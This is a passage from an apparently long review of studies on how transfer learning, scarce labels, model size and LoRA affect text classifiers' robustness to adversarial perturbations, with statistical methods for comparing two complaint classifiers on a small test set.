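Some of the swings in these results may come from chance in the directly trained models. Each one is the baseline for four comparisons, so a model that happened to be robust would make transfer look harmful in all four. On political bias, directly trained RoBERTa, GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large had the lowest attack success rates in the experiment, about 35%, and transfer raised all three by roughly 10 to 12 points. Directly trained Gemma and Phi-2 had the highest rates, 68% and 59%, and transfer lowered them by 9 and 8 points. If a model's robustness after training on 600 texts depends partly on chance, transfer should tend to look harmful against the most robust baselines and helpful against the least robust, as it did here.

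Luck of this kind would not raise the average, though, and attack success rose in 25 of the 30 pairings. Only a bias that affected most of the models at once would explain that, and it could have come from the sample of target texts. Turbal and colleagues drew one training set of 600 texts for each target, so an unusual draw would have affected all ten models.

Small test sets make the results noisier still. Each test set holds 1,000 texts, but every accuracy in the detailed tables is a multiple of 1/600, so the attacks probably ran on 600 texts, or on three batches of 200. If a model labels three quarters of 600 texts correctly, only 450 are left to attack, and a difference of 2 or 3 points in any one comparison could easily be chance. The tables also don't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

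A more basic difficulty is that the transferred models were trained for longer, as well as on different texts. A directly trained model processed up to 3,600 texts, counting repeats (six passes through 600), and a transferred model processed 12,000 more. The longer training may have moved the transferred model further from the original pretrained model, whatever the extra texts were about. Turbal and colleagues also had 12,000 labelled texts in each target domain. Training a model on those would have helped to separate the effect of longer training from that of changing subject, because if that model had also become easier to fool, the change of subject could not be the cause.

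The experiment therefore suggests that, for parent models with up to a few hundred million parameters, fine-tuning on a neighbouring subject first tends to make the final classifier somewhat easier to fool. The gain in clean accuracy usually does not make up for this. The health service has good reason to test the review-trained classifier against attacks before choosing it, but not to rule it out.

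### Models that learned in another language

Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, provide the main evidence in favour of transfer. They studied 13 pairs of languages, such as English and Welsh or Italian and Sicilian, in which one language has more data than the other. For each pair, they fine-tuned one copy of each multilingual parent model, MBERT and XLM-R, on the language with less data and another copy on the language with more, then tested both copies in the language with less data. The transferred copy, fine-tuned on the language with more data, saw no labelled text in the target language, whereas Turbal and colleagues' transferred models saw 600 target texts.

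The main task was entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The score, F1, is high only if a model finds most of the names and marks few other words by mistake. To test a model trained on French, Manafi and Krishnaswamy perturbed a Breton test file by replacing names that also occur in the French training file. For example, they could replace "Tour Eiffel" with "Bolz-enor Pariz", the Breton for Arc de Triomphe. They also took words around the names that occur in both files and replaced them with the most similar words that are not in the French file. The strongest perturbation combines both steps.

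| Parent | Training language | F1 before | F1 after combined perturbation | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBERT | Smaller (target) language | 92.5 | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| MBERT | Larger (source) language | 74.7 | 70.3 | 4.4 |
| XLM-R | Smaller (target) language | 90.6 | 73.0 | 17.6 |
| XLM-R | Larger (source) language | 70.4 | 66.1 | 4.3 |

The models trained in the target language lost about 17 points and the transferred ones about 4. The transferred models ended lower on average because they started much lower. In Welsh, an MBERT model trained on English lost 0.9 points and one trained on Welsh lost 17.6, but the Welsh-trained model still finished 13 points ahead. The transferred model finished ahead in only 6 of the 26 combinations of language pair and parent. Even if a smaller loss indicates robustness, the model trained in the target language would usually have given users better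 output.

The falls in score are also hard to compare. For their other task, Manafi and Krishnaswamy explain that when a model was trained in the target language, they looked for words shared between that language's own training and test files. So the Breton-trained model loses words that it met in Breton training, while the French-trained model loses only the words that French and Breton share. The scores suggest that they did the same for entity recognition. The Arabic-trained MBERT model scored 67.2 on Hindi both before and after the perturbation, while the Hindi-trained model fell from 86.7 to 66.7. If both had been tested on the same altered file, the Arabic-trained model's score would almost certainly have changed a little.

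A test built this way changes more of the text for some models than for others. If a model fails on half of the replaced names, replacing 10% of the names causes errors on 5% of all names, and replacing 40% causes errors on 20%, although the model is equally fragile in both cases. Names in a test file probably overlap more with training data in the same language than with training data in another, so the target-language models' scores may have fallen further simply because more of their test changed. The experiment does show that both kinds of model rely on words that appeared in their training data.

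Two simpler perturbations avoid this problem because they replace people's first names or place names with entries from a fixed list, whatever the model was trained on. With new first names, MBERT lost 1.0 point when trained in the target language and 0.9 when transferred. With new place names, the target-language model lost 3.7 points while the transferred one gained 2.2. XLM-R showed the same pattern. Although the place-name result favours transfer, the gain suggests that the perturbation made the test easier. A likely reason, according to Manafi and Krishnaswamy, is that many original place names were three to six tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the replacements mostly two, which makes it easier to mark where a name begins and ends. A model that already scores above 90 has little room to benefit from this.

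In their other task, which is closer to sorting complaints, the model reads a Wikipedia passage and picks its section title from four candidates. Transfer gave no protection in this task. Replacing shared context words lowered MBERT's accuracy by 5.4 points when it was trained in the target language and by 5.5 when it was transferred. XLM-R's accuracy fell by 7.6 and 9.5 points respectively. The apparent advantage of transfer in entity recognition may therefore depend on names, which often look the same in neighbouring languages.

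Most of the "smaller" languages were not especially short of data. Farsi and Catalan each had 100,000 passages for title prediction, the same as the larger languages. Sicilian had the fewest, at 1,400, and there both mBERT and XLM-R scored higher when trained on Italian than when trained on Sicilian, before and after the perturbation. MBERT's score fell from 71.0% to 66.2% when trained on Italian, and from 64.3% to 57.1% when trained on Sicilian. Results from one language are weak evidence, but they suggest that a transferred model can be the better choice under perturbation when labels are very scarce, mainly because it is more accurate to begin with.

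No adversary searched for the most harmful replacement in any of these tests, so the losses under a real attack could be much larger.

### Few labels and no source domain

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied scarce labels alone, without a source domain. They fine-tuned the pretrained model ALBERT-xxlarge on either a task's full training set or 64 labelled examples per class. They tested it on six English tasks from the GLUE benchmark and on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of perturbed versions that human readers had checked.

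With so few labels, ordinary fine-tuning often works badly because the new final layer starts from random weights. Prompt-based fine-tuning avoids adding this layer by having the model fill in missing words, as it did in pretraining. The developer adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to a film review and trains the model to complete it with "great" or "terrible". Nookala and colleagues tested three versions. LM-BFF uses one phrase and adds a few labelled examples to the input. PET trains separate models with different phrases and combines their answers. iPET also has the models label up to 500 unlabelled texts and trains them on each other's labels.

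| Training method | Labels | Accuracy on GLUE | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Whole training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64 per class | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 64 per class, plus unlabelled texts | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

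The relative drop is the difference between the two accuracies divided by the accuracy on GLUE. By this measure, LM-BFF was slightly less robust than full fine-tuning, while methods that used several phrases or unlabelled texts were more robust than full fine-tuning. The evidence against LM-BFF is weaker than Nookala and colleagues suggest. They write that it did worse than full fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, but their accuracy figures show this for only three, and the averages differ by just 1.6 percentage points.

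The relative drop also makes weak models look better than they are. Ordinary fine-tuning with 64 examples per class had the smallest drop, but it had little accuracy to lose. On RTE, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, it scored 56.9% on the original texts and 53.3% on the perturbed ones, a relative drop of only 6%. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy on perturbed texts, though iPET came within about a point of it with a small fraction of the labels. That might encourage a health service with a few hundred unlabelled complaints on file.

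Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples for LM-BFF on two tasks. In SST-2, the model sorts film reviews into two classes. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The results can be used to check the prediction that accuracy on perturbed texts keeps rising after clean accuracy has levelled off.

| Examples per class | SST-2: original / perturbed | SST-2: relative drop | MNLI: original / perturbed | MNLI: relative drop |
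|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6% / 56.5% | 39.0% | 69.1% / 49.1% | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2% / 55.3% | 40.7% | 75.2% / 49.9% | 33.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% / 54.1% | 42.4% | 76.7% / 47.1% | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2% / 58.8% | 37.6% | 80.8% / 51.7% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7% / 63.1% | 33.4% | 83.2% / 53.6% | 35.6% |

The film reviews fit the prediction fairly well. From 16 to 256 examples per class, accuracy rose by only 2.1 points on the original texts and by 6.6 on the perturbed ones, with all of the latter gain coming after 64 examples. The MNLI results do not fit, because accuracy rose by 14.1 points on the original texts and only 4.5 on the perturbed ones. The relative drop between original and perturbed texts was therefore larger at 256 examples than at 16. Nookala and colleagues describe the drop as shrinking on both tasks, which their MNLI figures contradict. One difference is that the model was already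 near its best accuracy on the film reviews with 32 labels in all, so further labels could improve little except robustness, while on MNLI it was still learning the task.

AdvGLUE limits what all of these results can show because it tests every model on the same texts, which were crafted to fool other models rather than these classifiers. A low score therefore partly reflects how well those texts fool a new model too, and a model unlike the original targets may look more robust than it is.

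### Shrinking the training set

Developers with little data often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training only a small set of parameters. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) examined three such methods: LoRA, adapters (small layers inserted into the model) and BitFit (which trains only the constants the model adds at each step). They trained on progressively smaller portions of Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 classes, and tested on questions with swapped words. Accuracy fell steeply as the training set shrank, in some cases by more than 50% with fewer than 1,000 examples. Cohen and colleagues present this as a sign that the methods are vulnerable to altered text when data are scarce.

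Most of the fall could simply be lost clean accuracy. With BERT as the parent, the same paper reports these accuracies on unaltered questions:

| Share of Banking77 training data | Adapters | BitFit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 78.3% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| 5% | 58.7% | 44.3% | 36.3% |

LoRA's accuracy on unperturbed text fell 55 points as the training data shrank. If swapping words always overturned a tenth of a model's correct answers, however much data it was trained on, LoRA's accuracy on swapped text would still fall from 82.4% to 32.7%, a drop of about 50 points, with no change in its fragility. Smaller training sets make a model more fragile only if the swaps overturn a larger share of its correct answers, which can't be determined from accuracy on swapped text alone.

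The curve also shows a larger drop in accuracy than a health service sorting text into two classes should expect. Five percent of Banking77's training data is about 500 questions, or six or seven per class. When Cohen and colleagues cut the training data to 5% on IMDB, a two-class set of film reviews, LoRA's clean accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 84.6%.

In a separate test in the paper, a model with LoRA trained on 1,000 examples of related word pairs scored 89.8% on clean pairs, 60.7% on pairs with a character deleted and 56.8% on pairs with two characters swapped. Clean accuracy can't explain these large losses. But the inputs are only a couple of words long, so one typo damages much more of the text than it would in a complaint. The test also used only one training size, so it doesn't show whether more data would help.

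### Larger models

In Turbal and colleagues' experiment, transfer harmed the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa less than the smaller ones. In the GPT-2 family, GPT-2-medium did about as badly as the smallest version, and only GPT-2-large, with 762 million parameters, did better. GPT-2-xl is twice the size of GPT-2-large but had a larger average rise in attack success. However, the researchers switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA for GPT-2-xl, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

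A larger model can be more robust in general without being less affected by transfer. Nookala and colleagues found that on film reviews, with 64 examples per class, accuracy on perturbed texts rose from 34.2% to 54.1% as ALBERT grew from 12 million to 235 million parameters. The relative drop in accuracy caused by perturbation shrank from 60% to 42% on film reviews, but barely changed on MNLI, from 37% to 39%. Pretraining mattered more than size. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are about the same size and scored 89.8% and 93.5% on the original film reviews, but 29.9% and 58.8% on the perturbed ones. For the health service, the choice of parent model might therefore matter more than whether to use the reviews.

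*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which covers a much wider range of sizes, also reports that larger fine-tuned classifiers are often harder to fool. On IMDB, the median attack success rate was almost 100% against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and under 20% against one with 12 billion. The paper stresses that size does not guarantee robustness. However, attacking larger models always took more compute, because each attempt requires running the model.

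Other tests show no steady trend with model size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models, which score the quality of a text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence worked better as size increased. In *FLUKE* (2025), a test of Llama models on maths problems, the benefit of size depended on the edit. As the model grew from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the failure score for altered spelling fell from 10% to 2%, but the score for added negation fell only from 22% to 17%. At 405 billion parameters, 7 of the 11 kinds of edit did more harm than at 70 billion. Neither experiment involved fine-tuning on a small domain, but they suggest that a larger model helps more against typos than against changes in meaning.

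### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of the parent unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $r = 12$, which Cohen and colleagues used for BERT, a 768-by-768 matrix has 18,432 trainable numbers instead of 589,824, or about 3%. If fine-tuning makes models fragile by erasing what the parent had learned, LoRA should limit the damage.

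Turbal and colleagues' results neither confirm nor refute this. The three LoRA models showed a higher attack success rate after transfer in 21 of 36 comparisons, against 67 of 84 for the fully fine-tuned models. But the LoRA models were also the largest, and two of them belonged to families with no fully fine-tuned member in the experiment. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More as finding that LoRA and similar methods withstand noise and attacks better than full fine-tuning, but in their own curve they compare only parameter-efficient methods with one another.

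In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same size, 400 million parameters, to judge whether a request to an AI system is safe. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with up to 15 random seeds per condition. When the models learned from the label alone, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. Training LoRA to write a reason after its verdict added 4.0 points and closed the gap, while a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the learning rate and the training target matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. We can't tell from a gap of 2 to 3 points in classification performance which method resists attacks better, but the gap shows that the effect of carelessly chosen training settings could be mistaken for an effect of LoRA.

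### Prompting a large model instead

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and give a large language model written instructions, such as "Is this complaint urgent or routine?" This suits small domains because it needs no training labels, so the health service could keep all 800 complaints for testing. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that large models given only instructions often matched or beat fine-tuned models similar to BERT, and did about as well in South Slavic languages as in English. The tasks included classifying sentiment in parliamentary speeches and topics in news articles. These results measure accuracy and provide little evidence of how the models would handle perturbed text.

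Alderete and colleagues compared their trained models with a prompted model of 8 billion parameters. The trained models did better on requests like those in their training data, but worse on two of three collections from elsewhere. They trailed by 8 to 23 points on adversarial jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety rules. They also marked 27% to 66% of harmless but alarming-looking requests as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. These false alarms suggest that the trained models had learned to react to alarming words, much as a complaint classifier might learn to react to the word "breath". But the prompted model was 20 times larger, so its advantage may come from its size or pretraining as much as from the absence of fine-tuning.

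*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of prompted large models in eight languages. Typos did the least harm in English, slightly more in German and French, and more still in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Performance also fell in Russian, by a relative 11.9% for the Gemma models, even though Russian has plenty of data. The paper suggests that the script matters as well as the amount of data, which would put a Welsh service in a better position than a Bengali one. These figures average over several kinds of task, so the drop for classification alone may differ.

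Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one under the same attack would settle which to use for a small language. Alderete and colleagues came closest to this comparison, but they studied only one task, and jailbreaks differ from edits that preserve a complaint's meaning.

### What each study compared

| Study | Comparison | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turbal and colleagues | Training on a neighbouring subject and then 600 target texts, against the 600 alone | Transferred models usually somewhat easier to fool; mixed for the largest models |
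| Manafi and Krishnaswamy | Training only in a larger language, against training only in the target language | Transferred models lost less on names, probably under a milder test; no advantage on title prediction |
| Nookala and colleagues | Few labels against full training sets, with the same pretrained model | Fewer correct answers on perturbed text with few labels; relative drop larger or smaller depending on the method |
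| Cohen and colleagues | The same fine-tuning methods with less and less training data | Lower accuracy on altered text, much of it probably lost clean accuracy |
| *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* | Fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes | Larger models often harder to fool |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | Reward models of three sizes | No steady benefit from size |
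| *FLUKE* | Llama models of three sizes on maths problems | Size helps with spelling, much less with negation |
| Alderete and colleagues | LoRA against full fine-tuning, and both against a larger prompted model | Small, closable gap between the methods; prompted model ahead on jailbreaks |
| *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* | Large models given typos in eight languages | English the most robust; larger losses in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Russian |

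## Designing a fair comparison with few test texts

The health service can use its own complaints to test whether transfer from the reviews makes a classifier easier to fool. Suppose, as before, that its directly trained model labels 160 of the 200 test complaints correctly and an attack flips 64 of those. The transferred model labels 166 correctly, and the attack flips 80 of them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
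|---|---|---|---|
| Directly trained | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Transferred | 83% | 48% | 43% |

The reviews seem to have raised clean accuracy by 3 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 5 points. How far the service should trust these numbers depends on how it built and attacked the models, and on how much the numbers would change with another 200 complaints.

### Choosing the comparison models

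Two models are enough for deciding which to install, but two more would help to explain the difference.

| Model | Training after pretraining | What comparing it with the transferred model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Directly trained | 600 complaints | The effect of adding the reviews |
| Source-only | 12,000 reviews | The effect of fine-tuning on complaints afterwards |
| Trained on more target data | 12,000 other complaints, then the 600 | The effect of the change of subject, with equally long training |

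The service doesn't have 12,000 more complaints, though another hospital might. If it can't get them, it can train an extra copy of the direct model for 20 more passes through the 600 complaints, which would match the amount of training in one pass through the 12,000 reviews. That copy will probably overfit, so it is a poor substitute for a model trained on more data, but it would show whether longer training alone can make a classifier easier to fool.

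### What to hold equal and what to vary

Both models should start from the same version of BERT, learn from the same 600 complaints and receive equal tuning effort. If the service tries ten learning rates for the transferred model and one for the direct model, it may measure the benefit of tuning rather than transfer.

Equal training on the target texts is harder to define. Turbal and colleagues kept the version of each model from the training pass with the best validation accuracy. Where the training losses of the direct and transferred models differed drastically, they adjusted the training until the losses were roughly comparable. This guards against comparing a model that has barely learned the task with one that has memorised its examples. But a transferred model may reach a given loss in fewer passes, so the service can usually match the loss or the number of passes but not both, and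 should report both.

The service should run the attack separately against each model, with the same permitted edits, similarity threshold and maximum number of queries. If it crafted texts to fool the direct model and then tested both models on them, the transferred model would appear more robust simply because the attack hadn't targeted it.

The service should repeat the comparison with a second source, such as letters to a housing association, because one set of reviews isn't enough to show what effect reviews in general would have. It should also repeat the training with different random seeds and different draws of complaints.

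### Choosing settings without the test complaints

The service can't use the 200 test complaints to choose the learning rate or the number of passes, because it would then pick whichever settings happened to suit those 200. Researchers normally use a separate validation set for this. Turbal and colleagues had 1,000 labelled validation texts beside their 600 training texts. A developer with 1,000 more labelled texts would probably train on most of them. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the "validation set illusion" in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) recommends counting validation examples as part of a method's labelled data.

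Cross-validation lets the service choose settings using only the 600 training complaints. The service splits them into five groups of 120, trains on four groups, checks accuracy on the fifth, and repeats until it has checked accuracy on every group. It then retrains on all 600 with the settings that did best on average. Evidence on how well this works with few labels is mixed. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) used cross-validation with as few as four target examples and found that performance mostly fell by less than 10% compared with using a large validation set. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that it chose poor settings for image models when each class had only a few examples. With 600 complaints in two classes, it should be fairly reliable.

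The service could instead fix the settings in advance. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) found performance relatively stable across a wide range of training steps and batch sizes, including with 100 labelled texts. The service could also train models with several settings and combine their predictions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tried this on satellite images with one labelled example per class. Nine individual settings averaged 60% accuracy and ranged from 42% to 71%, while the combination reached about 70%. But the combination is a new classifier, so the service would have to both attack and install it.

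### Attack success rates over different texts

The direct model's attack success rate of 40% refers to the 160 complaints that it first got right, and the transferred model's 48% to its own 166. These aren't all the same complaints. Suppose the results for each complaint were as follows:

| | Transferred: still right | Transferred: flipped | Transferred: wrong from the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
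| Direct: still right | 63 | 28 | 5 | 96 |
| Direct: flipped | 21 | 34 | 9 | 64 |
| Direct: wrong from the start | 2 | 18 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 86 | 80 | 34 | 200 |

The attack flipped 18 of the 20 complaints that only the transferred model had labelled correctly. These were probably hard cases that it got right by a narrow margin. They don't count towards the direct model's attack success rate, because it mislabelled them before the attack. So part of the transferred model's higher rate comes from its having labelled more hard complaints correctly to begin with.

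The remedy is to score the two models also on the 146 complaints that both got right, shown in the four cells at the top left. The attack flipped the direct model's answer on 55 of them (37.7%) and the transferred model's on 62 (42.5%). The gap shrinks from 8.2 points to 4.8.

The matched score leaves out the hard complaints on which the models differ, so the service should report it alongside the ordinary attack success rates. If the service is comparing several models, it should match them two at a time, because there may be few complaints that every model gets right.

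### When the measures disagree

In this example, the direct model has both the lower attack success rate and the higher accuracy under attack. The transferred model could have the higher accuracy under attack if its clean accuracy were high enough to make up for its fragility. With an attack success rate of 48%, it would need a clean accuracy above 0.48/0.52, or about 92%, to beat the direct model's 48% under attack. In Turbal and colleagues' experiment, transferring Phi-2 to gender bias raised its attack success rate from 51.4% to 51.9%, but also slightly raised its accuracy under attack, from 39.0% to 39.4%.

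Relative drop, the fall in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, equals the attack success rate if every initially wrong answer stays wrong, as happens when an attack skips those texts. But a fixed list of typos applied to every complaint can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Relative drop subtracts these gains from the losses, while the attack success rate counts only the losses. The following invented results come from such a list:

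| | Directly trained | Transferred | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the typos | 160 | 166 | Transferred |
| Right answers that became wrong | 48 | 44 | |
| Wrong answers that became right | 12 | 4 | |
| Right after the typos | 124 | 126 | |
| Attack success rate | 30.0% | 26.5% | Transferred |
| Relative drop | 22.5% | 24.1% | Directly trained |
| Accuracy on the altered texts | 62.0% | 63.0% | Transferred |

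The direct model changed its answer on 60 complaints and the transferred model on 48, but the direct model has the smaller relative drop because more of its changes happened to be corrections. The attack success rate is therefore the better measure of how easily an answer can be overturned.

For choosing a model, the number of correct answers matters more. If a share $q$ of incoming complaints has been altered by an attacker, the expected accuracies in the main example are

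$$\text{direct: } 0.80 - 0.32q, \qquad \text{transferred: } 0.83 - 0.40q.$$

The transferred model gives more correct answers when $q$ is below 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. A service that expects only an occasional dishonest complaint might therefore reasonably choose it, even though it is more fragile, if the 3-point gain in clean accuracy is real and all errors are equally harmful.

### How uncertain the 8-point rise is

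A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ texts is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If an attack changes the model's prediction on none of 20 texts, this formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests that the model can't be fooled.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For each candidate value of the true rate, it asks whether the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it uses the candidate value to calculate the standard error. The values that pass form the interval

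$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If an attack flips none of the predictions on 20 texts, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 16%. For the complaint classifiers, the interval is 33% to 48% for the direct model and 41% to 56% for the transferred model.

Researchers disagree about when the simple interval is good enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model evaluations and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well. The choice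 matters a great deal when rates are very low or very high, or when the test is very small, but it makes little difference to the complaint classifiers because either formula suits rates near 40% on 160 texts.

The service is mainly interested in the difference between the two models. Treating their results as independent gives

$$0.082 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{160} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{166}},$$

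or about −3 to +19 points. The transferred model could be much easier to fool, or slightly harder.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which allow a more direct statement. If every attack success rate was equally plausible before the test, these results give about a 93% probability that the transferred model is easier to fool. That might be enough to prefer the direct model if the service expects frequent attacks, but it is weaker support for a published claim.

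### Comparing the models complaint by complaint

The calculation above does not account for both models being tested on the same complaints. Some complaints are easy to attack whichever model is used, and a paired analysis removes much of this shared variation.

McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the models' results differ. If $b$ texts went one way and $c$ the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

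A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. With few disagreements, the exact version of the test is better. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates the probability directly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to the exact version below 25 disagreements.

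Of the 146 complaints that both models classified correctly before the attack, the attack flipped 28 for the transferred model only and 21 for the direct model only. McNemar's statistic is 7²/49, or 1, and the exact p-value is about 0.4. Across all 200 complaints, only the direct model was right under attack on 33 and only the transferred model on 23, which gives a statistic of 10²/56, or 1.8. Neither difference is significant.

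The paired bootstrap can compare the two models' ordinary attack success rates, which McNemar's test can't do because the rates cover different complaints. The service draws 200 complaints at random from its 200, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both models' results together for each complaint drawn, recalculates both attack success rates and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval for the difference.

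With the results in the large table, this interval is about −1 to +17 points, narrower than the unpaired −3 to +19. Pairing helps more for accuracy under attack, where the interval for the 5-point fall is about −15 to +5 unpaired and −12 to +2 paired. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small tests, so the service shouldn't treat an interval that only just excludes zero as strong evidence of a difference.

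### Thirteen answers in 200

Published comparisons often leave out the counts that a paired test needs. *Mere Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two BERT classifiers trained on Amazon book reviews and tested on 200 kitchen-product reviews altered with TextFooler. Neither model had seen labelled kitchen reviews. BERT-CE used ordinary training, while COBE used contrastive learning, which gives texts with the same label similar representations and texts with different labels dissimilar ones. COBE classifies a new review by the labels of the most similar training reviews.

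COBE was right on 78.0% of the altered reviews and BERT-CE on 71.5%, or 156 and 143 of the 200. Luo, Guo and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning makes models more robust. The net difference is 13 reviews, and its strength depends on how often the models disagreed:

| Only COBE right | Only BERT-CE right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 33 | 20 | 0.10 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows. The difference between the models is significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 40 reviews, which is quick to check by comparing their two lists of predictions.

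COBE also scored higher on another 200 altered reviews from many product types, by 81.0% to 73.5%, with both models trained on 16 domains. If the two sets share no reviews, its combined lead of 28 in 400 would be statistically significant even if the models' errors were unrelated. The lead is therefore probably not due to chance.

It is less clear that contrastive learning protects a model against attack, because COBE was also more accurate on unaltered kitchen reviews (92.9% against 89.1%). If it had kept the same proportion of its clean accuracy as BERT-CE did, it would have scored about 74.6% on the altered reviews, so nearly half of its 6.5-point lead could come from clean accuracy, though the 200 reviews may not have been typical. BERT-CE's 71.5% is also far higher than BERT models usually score when TextFooler attacks them directly, which suggests that the attack targeted some other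 model. The test may therefore measure how well the two models handle text crafted to fool a different one, rather than how well they withstand direct attacks.

### How many complaints the test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the true attack success rates are 40% and 48%, and the service wants an 80% chance of a significant result. For an unpaired test, each model needs about

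$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.48 \times 0.52)}{0.08^2} \approx 600$$

attacked texts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At 80% clean accuracy, it takes about 750 test complaints to yield that many. With 200, its power is about 31%.

A test with low power can mislead even when its result is significant. With about 160 attacked texts per model, the difference between two models must exceed roughly 11 points to be significant. If the true difference is 8 points, every significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate it by at least a third. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn of this exaggeration in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and note that a significant result from a low-powered test may also point in the wrong direction.

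Paired tests need fewer texts if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. With the pattern of disagreement in the large table, about 540 test complaints would be enough. The service can estimate the pattern from a small pilot, then follow Card and colleagues' method of simulating thousands of test sets with the assumed difference and disagreement, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it detects the difference. For one English benchmark with 147 test items, Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat a 94.5%-accurate one by about 5 points for the test to detect the difference. This gap is smaller than the one the complaint example requires because such accurate models agree on most items.

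The service has only 200 test complaints, but it can test on all 800 of its labelled complaints. It splits them into four groups of 200, trains each kind of model on three groups (600 complaints) and attacks it on the fourth. It must choose the settings for each round using only that round's 600 training complaints. After four rounds, each complaint has been used once to test models that weren't trained on it. The rounds share training complaints, so their results aren't fully independent. The results also measure the training method rather than any one classifier that the service might install. Even so, this is probably the least expensive way to get a usefully precise comparison without labelling more complaints.

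For a prompted language model whose answers vary between attempts, averaging several answers per question also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation between answers usually exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so repeated answers don't help.

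### Differences between training runs

Intervals based on test complaints treat the trained models as fixed, so they help the service decide which of two finished classifiers to install. They can't show whether training on reviews generally makes classifiers easier to fool, because another seed or a different set of 600 training complaints might have produced quite different models.

With very few labels, these differences can be large. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one image model on satellite photographs with a single example per class, accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on which examples they drew. With six hundred complaints, the choice of examples matters less, but robustness can still vary even when clean accuracy is stable.

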